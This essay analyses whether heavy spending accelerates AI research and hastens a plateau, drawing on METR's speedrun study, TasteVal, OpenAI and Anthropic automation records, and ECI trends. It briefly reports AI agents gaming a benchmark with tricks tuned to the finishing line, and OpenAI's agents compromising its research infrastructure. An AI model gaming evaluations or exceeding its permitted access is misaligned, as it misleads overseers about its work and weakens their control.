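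The early records were much cheaper, at about $200 for each 1% improvement, because contestants mostly copied or adapted existing techniques. In METR's data, a new idea took about eight times as much work per 1% as a borrowed one. Contestants did use up the techniques they could borrow cheaply, but the cost of a further 1% did not clearly rise from January 2025 onward, when original work became more important.

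Algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed to train a model at GPT-2's level by about 700-fold since 2019, yet a skilled person can still find another 1% reduction in about two days. This counts against early exhaustion of pretraining methods, because finding that reduction should be much harder if researchers had already found nearly every worthwhile improvement.

The steady working time per 1% improvement is weaker evidence than the 700-fold gain suggests, however, because METR observed it only while speed roughly doubled. A doubling should raise the working time for each further 1% by 25% with the value of β from GATE, or by 39% with the value from Stockfish, and METR's estimates are too rough to detect either increase. METR doubts that the working time would stay flat over a wider range. Over the whole 700-fold gain, GATE's value would imply an eightfold rise, but nobody measured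 how much work a 1% improvement took in 2019.

The data make a sharper rise in the effort needed for each gain unlikely. Under the finite-pool model, if contestants had gone from using half the pool to using 90% of it since January 2025, each further gain would now take five times as much effort. Even rough estimates would probably show an increase that large.

Improvements in the contributors' tools and intuition could also hide rising difficulty. The contributors said that the remaining ideas were getting harder to find, but that these improvements had been enough to compensate. They may also have had better AI coding tools by 2026. Uncounted work could hide rising difficulty too, because the figures leave out most of the background thinking and all the work behind published research. One contributor spent around 500 hours over a year thinking about ideas and discussing them with others.

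The speedrun is also unusually convenient to work on, because a contestant can test a change in minutes, whereas developers of a leading model may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they know whether a change works. Some changes that speed up a tiny model's training don't help a large one. Still, at least one method invented for the speedrun is now widely used elsewhere. It is Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training.

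The contest's small size is its biggest limitation as evidence about an early plateau. METR estimates that people spent about 1,650 hours on it in total, less than a year's work for one full-time employee. A field with thousands of researchers might exhaust its ideas much faster, or waste more effort on duplicated work. The speedrun shows that ideas remain after seven years of work on small language models, but it doesn't show what happens when a great many people search for them at once.

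### AI agents on the same problem

METR then ran six AI models on the speedrun as autonomous agents, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own processing and experiments. To compare the agents with people, METR defines an "expenditure horizon", the budget beyond which a person achieves more than the agent for the same money.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR retested them. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, at about $3,300. It improved the record by around 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 by around 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only 50–60% of those gains. Some of the rest relied on tricks tuned to the exact finishing line.

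These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to about $14,400. If it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. The size of the agents' improvement is more certain. It was equivalent to one or two ordinary human contributions.

The agents made some quick gains and then mostly stalled. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variations, largely different combinations of the same few settings. METR explains this with an "apple-picking" model, in which an agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply, leaving none for a second copy of the same agent. Doubling the spending therefore doesn't double the gain, even when the first thousand dollars buys more progress than it would with a person.

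The number of improvements that can be found within a paradigm therefore depends partly on who is searching. With a large budget, today's agents could find all the easy improvements within months and leave the harder ones untouched. A more capable model could then find some of those, so progress might come in bursts as each new model arrives.

People and agents also used compute differently. The two contributors each spent only about $3,000–4,000 on compute across all their records, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." In most of the agents' runs, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost. METR thinks the agents ran many experiments inefficiently, partly because they always had 32 chips available. At least on this small problem, human thought could replace a good deal of the compute used for experiments.

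### Many agents at once

AI companies can also run thousands of copies of a model in parallel. Some forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume this greatly speeds up software progress. Chan and colleagues (2026), for example, assume that doubling the effective research workforce makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, compared with 0.39 for Stockfish.

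In an October 2026 essay, Naam argues that experiments with teams of AI agents don't support such assumptions. More agents can solve many problems sooner, but he thinks they do much less to help a system solve harder ones. He describes these returns as logarithmic at best, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents brings the same small gain, and in some cases the gains shrink or stop. He also says there is less experimental evidence than he would like.

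Simple probability shows why returns might be logarithmic. Suppose each agent works alone and somebody can recognise a correct answer. If each agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 20 agents succeeds is 88%. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, 10,000 agents have only a 1% chance. When each step up in difficulty cuts an agent's chance of success tenfold, a laboratory needs ten times as many agents to solve problems one step harder.

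Agents can also share their work, which changes this calculation. One might prove part of a theorem that another uses, or a thousand might waste time on the same mistake. OpenAI announced in 2026 that about 10,000 agents working together for 88 hours had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't show how much the extra ones contributed. A fair test would give one agent, then 100, then 10,000 the same problem and the same amount of time.

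However, his comparison with the forecasts is not quite like for like. λ measures how quickly a field makes improvements, and a field with many moderately easy improvements left would benefit from making them sooner, even if no agent could solve anything harder. Weak returns on hard problems matter most once those easier improvements run out. If returns on hard problems are weak, large teams of agents would strengthen the early-plateau argument, because they would speed up the use of the existing pool of improvements more than they added to it.

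In earlier trials for METR's study, each agent had one machine with eight chips. When METR gave them four machines and let them run experiments in parallel, the agents waited less and used up their processing budget about twice as fast, but METR informally judged that their experiments became only slightly more ambitious.

### Better judgement instead of more agents

More spending can also buy better choices of experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to choose experiments well, which researchers call "taste", on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI model wrote the code. Each run had 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best expert's result was the standard for comparison.

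Jaffe and Sherburn calculate a "compute multiplier", which is 2 if a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human run. Opus 4.8, the strongest model in METR's speedrun study, scored only 0.84, so that study probably understates what current agents can do.

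For leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Final scores relative to the expert's, ignoring computing time, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. Models have rapidly become faster at reaching a given result, but their best results have improved more slowly.

Both trends can hold because scores flatten during a run. If the last 20 hours add very little, a slightly better researcher can match the final score in half the time. A large reduction in compute may therefore correspond to only a modest gain in what a researcher can achieve.

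Jaffe and Sherburn also tested spending more on each researcher by making Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) or the current experiment had finished. The model became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, and the cost of a run rose by 53%. It predicted results in advance and searched the literature more widely.

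Taken at face value, spending 53% more per experiment-hour for 1.38 times the pace implies a λ of about 0.76. That would be much better than Stockfish's 0.39, perhaps because thinking longer avoids some of the duplicated work that comes with adding researchers. However, the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped at all.

Better taste could strengthen the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. On these tasks, each extra ECI point makes experiment compute about 16% more productive. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that, in a fully automated laboratory, this gain would make the loop self-sustaining under most plausible values for the benefit of better AI researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would be self-sustaining only under the more optimistic values, and under none of them if experiments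 took more than about 30% of spending.

That calculation assumes taste improves as quickly in real laboratories as it did on these tasks, but real research rarely has such a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The tasks also supplied the problem, so they don't test whether a model can pick one worth solving.

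They also provide little evidence about the search for a new paradigm. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none included a component new to the literature. Most of the stronger ones combined known techniques. The human experts didn't invent anything either. About 72% of their submissions combined known techniques, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified one. A task that allows 40 hours on a single chip probably leaves little room for invention.

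## What AI companies' own records show

Short contests and forty-hour tasks don't show what happens inside a company that spends billions. Money speeds up progress there only if it pays for more or better experiments and those experiments lead to better models. OpenAI and Anthropic have published records relevant to both steps, but the companies decide what to count and what to leave out.

### Where the compute goes

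OpenAI uses most of its research compute to find out what works. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90% went to trial runs, basic research, generating artificial training data and similar work.

Epoch AI based these figures on reports of OpenAI's total compute bill and its own estimates of what it cost to train each model OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025. Research spending outside those final training runs is the remainder, so it includes the cost of any large model that OpenAI trained but never released.

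The $5 billion excludes the cost of serving users. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which puts the 2025 budget at about $17 billion. By these rough figures, research took a little over half of the 2025 budget, and serving users presumably took most of the rest. If that share held in 2026, OpenAI would spend about $27 billion on research compute, more than five times as much as in 2024, though growing demand from customers may have reduced the share.

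So a good part of the money does seem to go to experiments, which the companies' capital spending figures couldn't show. Epoch AI adds that if most of the cost is exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can reproduce the result for a fraction of the price. Otherwise, the competitor has to pay for much of the same exploration again.

Heavy spending does not guarantee results either. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counted five companies in the spring of 2026 that had been able to spend the billions a leading model requires, and judged that three had achieved little success. It blamed Meta's difficulties on dysfunction and changes of leadership. This is one commentator's verdict, but it suggests that two laboratories with the same budget can have very different values of θ, the general productivity of research in the Jones law.

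### People, chips and agents

Part of a bigger research budget can go to higher pay for the same researchers, as Goolsbee found with US government research spending. It is hard to tell how much this happens in AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how AI is changing the company's research, gives neither the number of researchers nor their pay, and outsiders would need both to separate hiring from pay rises.

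The report does show that OpenAI is using far more AI labour per researcher, in the form of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with limited supervision. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* put the October median at $2,400 and the 90th percentile at $23,000.

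$2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, which would pay for two full-time people at the $150 an hour that METR used in its speedrun study. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower than its list price, and spending can also rise when staff switch to a more expensive model. Agents' running time does not depend on model prices. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) gives 5.7 eight-hour agent shifts per researcher per day, 11 times as many as in May.

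In separate questions, OpenAI also asked staff how much of their team's headcount and how much of its compute they would give up to keep the latest coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of compute. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), 101 people answered.

These answers allow a rough estimate of what the agents are worth. Suppose research effort is L^a × E^(1−a), where L is the number of researchers, E is compute, and a is the weight on researchers. If losing 40% of researchers and losing 30% of compute would reduce effort equally, then 0.6^a = 0.7^(1−a), so a is about 0.41 and compute counts somewhat more than researchers. Either loss would cut effort by about 19%, so keeping the agents is worth about a 23% increase in research effort (1/0.81 ≈ 1.23).

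That is far less than the growth in agent use might suggest. The gain could be even smaller, because a team that had to lose 40% of its members would keep the best ones. But staff may have compared the latest agents with older ones rather than with no AI, in which case the total benefit of AI is larger. Infobae reports that in another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Their answers are weak evidence because none of them had to make the trade.

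### Far more tokens, somewhat more experiments

OpenAI's September report counts 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which median daily spending rises from about $50 in April to about $150 in June, then steeply to $600 by late August. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the jump came more from a better model than from a decision to spend more.

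The number of experiments per active experimenter in August was also the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI says this coincided with wider use of Codex, its coding agent, but that its available compute had also grown significantly.

Ramez Naam reports a much larger gap: token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* also cites OpenAI for a 124-fold rise since December in the output of a typical research employee's agents. The report's text gives no figure for the increase in experiments, so the 1.6 is best treated as Naam's reading of a chart. The gap is probably real, but these figures are weak evidence of its exact size.

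The figure of 124 is also too high as a measure of growth in research labour, because agents did very little in December. If an agent's hour were worth a person's, adding 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday would multiply labour by about four. A 1.6-fold rise in experiments would then correspond to an exponent of about 0.33, close to the 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues found for Stockfish. The two exponents may be close by chance, since this calculation counts experiments rather than discoveries and an agent's hour is not really worth a person's.

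The two numbers also cover different groups of people. OpenAI defines a "researcher" as anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, while the experiments figure covers only people who run experiments. If agents helped more people start running experiments, the total number of experiments would have risen more than 1.6-fold.

Even so, there are good reasons for agent labour to grow much faster than experiments. Suppose each experiment takes a researcher five days, and agents make the coding almost instant:

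| Step | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Write and debug the code | 2 days | almost none |
| Wait for chips and run the experiment | 2 days | 2 days |
| Interpret the result and choose the next experiment | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 5 days | 3 days |

The researcher can now run 1.67 times as many experiments, however many tokens the agents use. Benjamin Jones describes this limit for partly automated research, and computer engineers call it Amdahl's law. Running several experiments at once would reduce the waiting, but only if there were enough chips and the researcher could keep up with the results.

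OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that code review by its staff had become a bottleneck because Claude was writing so much code.

Agents still need a lot of checking. Over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Naam notes that, in OpenAI's data, agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time even on tasks of under 15 minutes. A researcher running ten agents would therefore find at least one failure in most batches of short tasks, without knowing in advance which agent would fail.

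Some of the extra tokens went to work other than running more experiments. OpenAI found notable growth in the use of agents to monitor training runs and answer technical questions. One team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments because so few people came. Using agents this way saves researchers' time, but they can run more experiments only if they have the chips.

Agents may instead have contributed little to the rise in experiments. If OpenAI's compute roughly tripled in a year, as its budget did, the extra chips alone could explain a 1.6-fold increase in experiments per person. Outsiders could separate the two effects only if OpenAI published how many chips were available to each experimenter and how large each experiment was over the same months.

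By October the agents had become more reliable. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success rates varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks but only 25% of coding tasks for the systems that serve models. OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the success rates could rise or fall without any change in the agents themselves.

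People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers, when asked about the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said his idea had only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Who supplies the ideas matters for the early-plateau argument because agents that mainly carry out people's ideas would help a field use up its known possibilities faster than they helped it find new ones. The answers about GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that this division of labour may be starting to change.

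The effect on finished models is smaller than any of the activity figures. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024. The first rate is 17% higher, but the two aren't comparable because they use different benchmarks and cover different companies' models. Most of the growth in agent use came after May, so any research it made possible may not have reached a finished model yet.

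### How much faster Anthropic is moving

Anthropic measures the use of AI in its research with its R&D Automation Index, which grades work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI acts without a person. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude did not work at AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

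If the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no human time, and people had done the rest at their old pace, the company would have been 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people still supervise AL4 work, or larger, because Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead. The share isn't a direct measure of speedup, and it would also rise if Claude took on extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

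Anthropic builds the index from internal records such as Slack messages. In Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

The company's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, estimate speed more directly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists the successive estimates, which were a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. Neither figure amounts to a doubling of the pace, even with contributions other than AI's included.

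METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. In its report of 5 November, METR found that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining points on Anthropic's version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's broader judgement that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes models that Anthropic had not released.

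METR thinks AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it is very unsure of that figure. That share of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is less than a doubling, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could easily be above 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

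The central estimate, if right, is the best evidence so far for the first step in the early-plateau argument. At 1.9 times the old pace, fifteen years of work would take just under eight years. Across METR's range, it would take between five and eleven and a half years.

However, some of the speed-up may not reflect faster research at the frontier. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with competitors. A company that is behind can borrow what others have found. In the NanoGPT speedrun, borrowing took about an eighth as much work per gain as coming up with a new idea. METR itself warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

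Sources also disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to money. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, according to Naam, though their analysis does not settle how much AI contributed.

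Both findings could be right. Anthropic could have bought more compute for experiments while its training runs grew at the usual rate. AI labour also costs money, because agents need chips to run, and in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An acceleration "due to AI" can therefore also be due to spending. It makes little difference to the early-plateau argument whether the money paid for agents, experiments or people, as long as the research went faster.

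METR also looked for major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of any. This counts against the idea that Anthropic is close to exhausting its methods, but METR isn't confident in this finding, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence it considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to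 tell exactly how much, and promised a separate analysis by Anthropic.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models. METR's researchers disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR is a more independent source than Anthropic's index, but it still depends on what Anthropic chose to show it.

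Staff estimates are a poor substitute for the missing evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its strongest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because a gain in individual productivity doesn't produce an equal gain for the company.

People can even misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes an early 2025 study in which METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the programmers' error is still a reason for caution about people's own estimates. Small surveys are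 also easy to misreport. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### When OpenAI restricted one model

An interruption to training at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It brought the service back with many more restrictions, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new rules.

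On 7 August OpenAI found early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the most dangerous category in its safety framework. It moved work on Astra to more secure environments. The following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the drop.

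The other models must have had about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra beforehand, because their 17.2% rise offset 85% of Astra's 59.2% fall. Astra therefore had about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI can evidently shift its research capital very easily, at least between models of the same general kind. Within a week, chips that could no longer run one project were running others. Restricting a single model may therefore do little to reduce a company's research effort. The July shutdown did reduce compute use, because it hit a service that many projects shared and their work could not be moved elsewhere.

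Some of the increase might have happened anyway. Teams were still recovering from the July restrictions, so work on other models could have been growing before Astra's chips became available. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with substitution and fits what researchers told it, but the data cover only one week at one company, with no control group.

The episode also doesn't show whether chips could move as easily to a different paradigm. A team working on another language model can use reassigned chips at once because its code and training methods already exist, but a team working on a new kind of network might need months to write the software before it could use many chips. If the field's main method stopped working, that delay would matter more than how quickly OpenAI can reassign chips.

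The allocation figures don't measure how much progress the reassigned chips produced. Researchers had presumably put their most valuable experiments on Astra first, so the replacements were probably less valuable, though a few might have turned out better than the original experiments. OpenAI still released Astra in September, and it hasn't published an estimate of how much sooner the model would have been ready without the restrictions.

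## Capability trends and the shift from pretraining to reasoning models

If AI had reached a plateau, the best new models would be improving on the old ones more slowly than before. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes this easy to check because it puts models from different years on one scale. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, and Epoch AI requires at least four scores for each model. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models scored on several benchmarks, so a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same score on an easy one.

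The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, according to Globaia, which charts the index. A score is therefore useful only for comparing one model with another. Older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds models and recalculates.

### The pace since 2023

The highest score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that, according to Epoch AI. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which are language models trained with reinforcement learning that rewards them for solving problems through long chains of intermediate steps. Epoch AI later fitted a line to the record-setting models since the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and found a rise of 14 points a year.

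| Record-setting model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The pace of improvement has hardly changed since reasoning models arrived. The record score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

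Epoch AI fitted its line to models released up to June 2026, so later models provide a test of it. The line predicted a score of about 165 at the start of September. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September with a score of 166. By November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

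A sudden stop in progress would take a while to notice. The trend implies a record of about 168 in mid-November, with Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record running from roughly 164 to 174. That range rises over time, but if the record had stayed at Astra's 166, it would not have fallen below the range until the end of December.

METR's time horizon, the other long-running measure, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's January 2026 results, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In the spring, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer time horizons.

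METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, and the update finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the title adds that they are getting harder to measure.

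Models do much worse when a task depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so progress could be slower in other kinds of work without much effect on the best-known charts.

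Tests on real work give some support to this worry. Hong gave six models, including the top two on the ECI, tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Naam calculates that over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models could complete research tasks of only about 15 minutes with 80% reliability. If METR's horizons had kept pace with the ECI, the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would be about four hours. In a later article, Naam adds that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predicted.

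AI can still be improving at real work despite a large gap between its performance on tests and on real work. OpenAI's agents roughly doubled their unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October. That period is too short to show whether real-world progress is speeding up or slowing down.

### Equal points can mean multiplied abilities

Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that a five-point rise in the ECI corresponds to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would become about seven times as long each year. Linear growth in the ECI may therefore correspond to exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can do.

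Whether returns to spending appear to be diminishing depends on how capability is measured. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft grew 66% in 2025 and is on course to grow about 75% in 2026, while the ECI record has kept rising by about 15 points a year. For each $100 billion these companies spent, the record rose about 3.6 points in 2025 and is rising about 2 points in 2026. But a 15-point rise corresponds to three doublings of the time horizon, an eightfold increase, so each dollar adds more hours to the work a model can complete than it did a year ago.

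Progress shows no plateau, whether measured per year or per doubling of capital spending. A steady gain of 15 points a year equals about 20 points per doubling in 2025 and 19 in 2026. If ideas were running out, the gain per doubling would fall sharply. But capital spending is a poor measure of research effort, so only a large change would show up in these figures.

Higher spending may have contributed to the acceleration. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and the four companies' capital spending rose 62% that year. Epoch AI also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. Since spending and training methods changed at about the same time, the dates alone can't show how much each contributed.

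### From pretraining to reasoning training

The shift to reasoning training is the best available test of the argument that heavy investment makes methods plateau sooner, because pretraining was heavily funded and seemed to be reaching its limits, and reasoning training was a possible successor.

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It reported that o1's scores on a mathematics contest rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time on each question.

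Two months later, several news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were giving disappointing results. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar problems at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had strongly promoted scaling at OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In a December talk he predicted that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because computing power was still growing but the supply of internet data was not.

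OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had tried it early, wrote that it represented about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. Developers paid 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. Its ECI score was 137.6, five points below o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier. GPT-4.1, a far cheaper OpenAI model that also lacked long reasoning, came out in April and scored within 0.1 points of GPT-4.5. OpenAI then withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers.

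GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored 150. Epoch AI estimated at the time that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which is unusual for a new flagship model. Its explanation was that OpenAI could get more improvement for its money by giving a smaller model more reasoning training. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs later.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, provided a cleaner comparison by releasing two models built on the same pretrained network. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 133.1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released less than four weeks later, scored 139.7. The gain of 6.6 points is about what leading models without reasoning had been gaining in a year. DeepSeek later reported that the reasoning training cost about $294,000, roughly a twentieth of the $5.6 million it had reported for training V3.

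### Whether pretraining plateaued

The best ECI score for models without reasoning rose by only 2.2 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4o in May 2024, then by about 11 points a year from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Non-reasoning models were therefore improving faster than before when the reports of disappointment came out. GPT-4.5 scored two points above the line Epoch AI fitted to these models, but it looked poor mainly because o1 was already better.

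These models also benefited from better data and better post-training, so their scores don't isolate what a larger pretraining run adds. GPT-4.5 is closer to a direct test. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each e-fold increase in training compute adds about 6.5 ECI points, so a tenfold increase would add about 15. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points more than GPT-4, even though two years of better algorithms should also have helped. That is some evidence of a shortfall, but GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points either way.

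The record then becomes hard to follow, because the leading companies put most of their effort into reasoning models. Epoch AI's non-reasoning series ends with GPT-4.5. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model without long reasoning, in July 2025, less than five months after GPT-4.5. Kimi K2 scored 140.6, three points more than GPT-4.5, but Moonshot had also used reinforcement learning to train it.

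Pretraining seems to have kept bringing gains after that. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, credited improved pretraining for a drastic jump and said he saw no walls ahead. The model scored 7 points more than Google's best model of five months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model of that name to big bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Neither company has published a comparison showing how much of its model's gain came from pretraining.

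Outside evidence is indirect. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Claude Fable 5 scored 40 on its test of factual knowledge, 7 points above the previous best, mostly because it answered more questions correctly. Among models whose size is public, larger ones tend to score higher on this test, so Artificial Analysis thinks Fable 5 may be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. If so, Anthropic still found greater size worth paying for in 2026. However, a better choice of training text could also have raised the score.

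Pretraining probably stopped being the cheapest way to improve models in 2024 and 2025, but that doesn't mean it plateaued. OpenAI could have stopped enlarging its models because reasoning training offered a better return, even if a larger model would still have been an improvement.

### Whether money hastened the change

Heavy investment very likely let OpenAI build GPT-4.5 sooner. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. If it had only doubled each year, a tenfold increase would have taken more than three years, and OpenAI would have seen the disappointing returns from it perhaps two years later.

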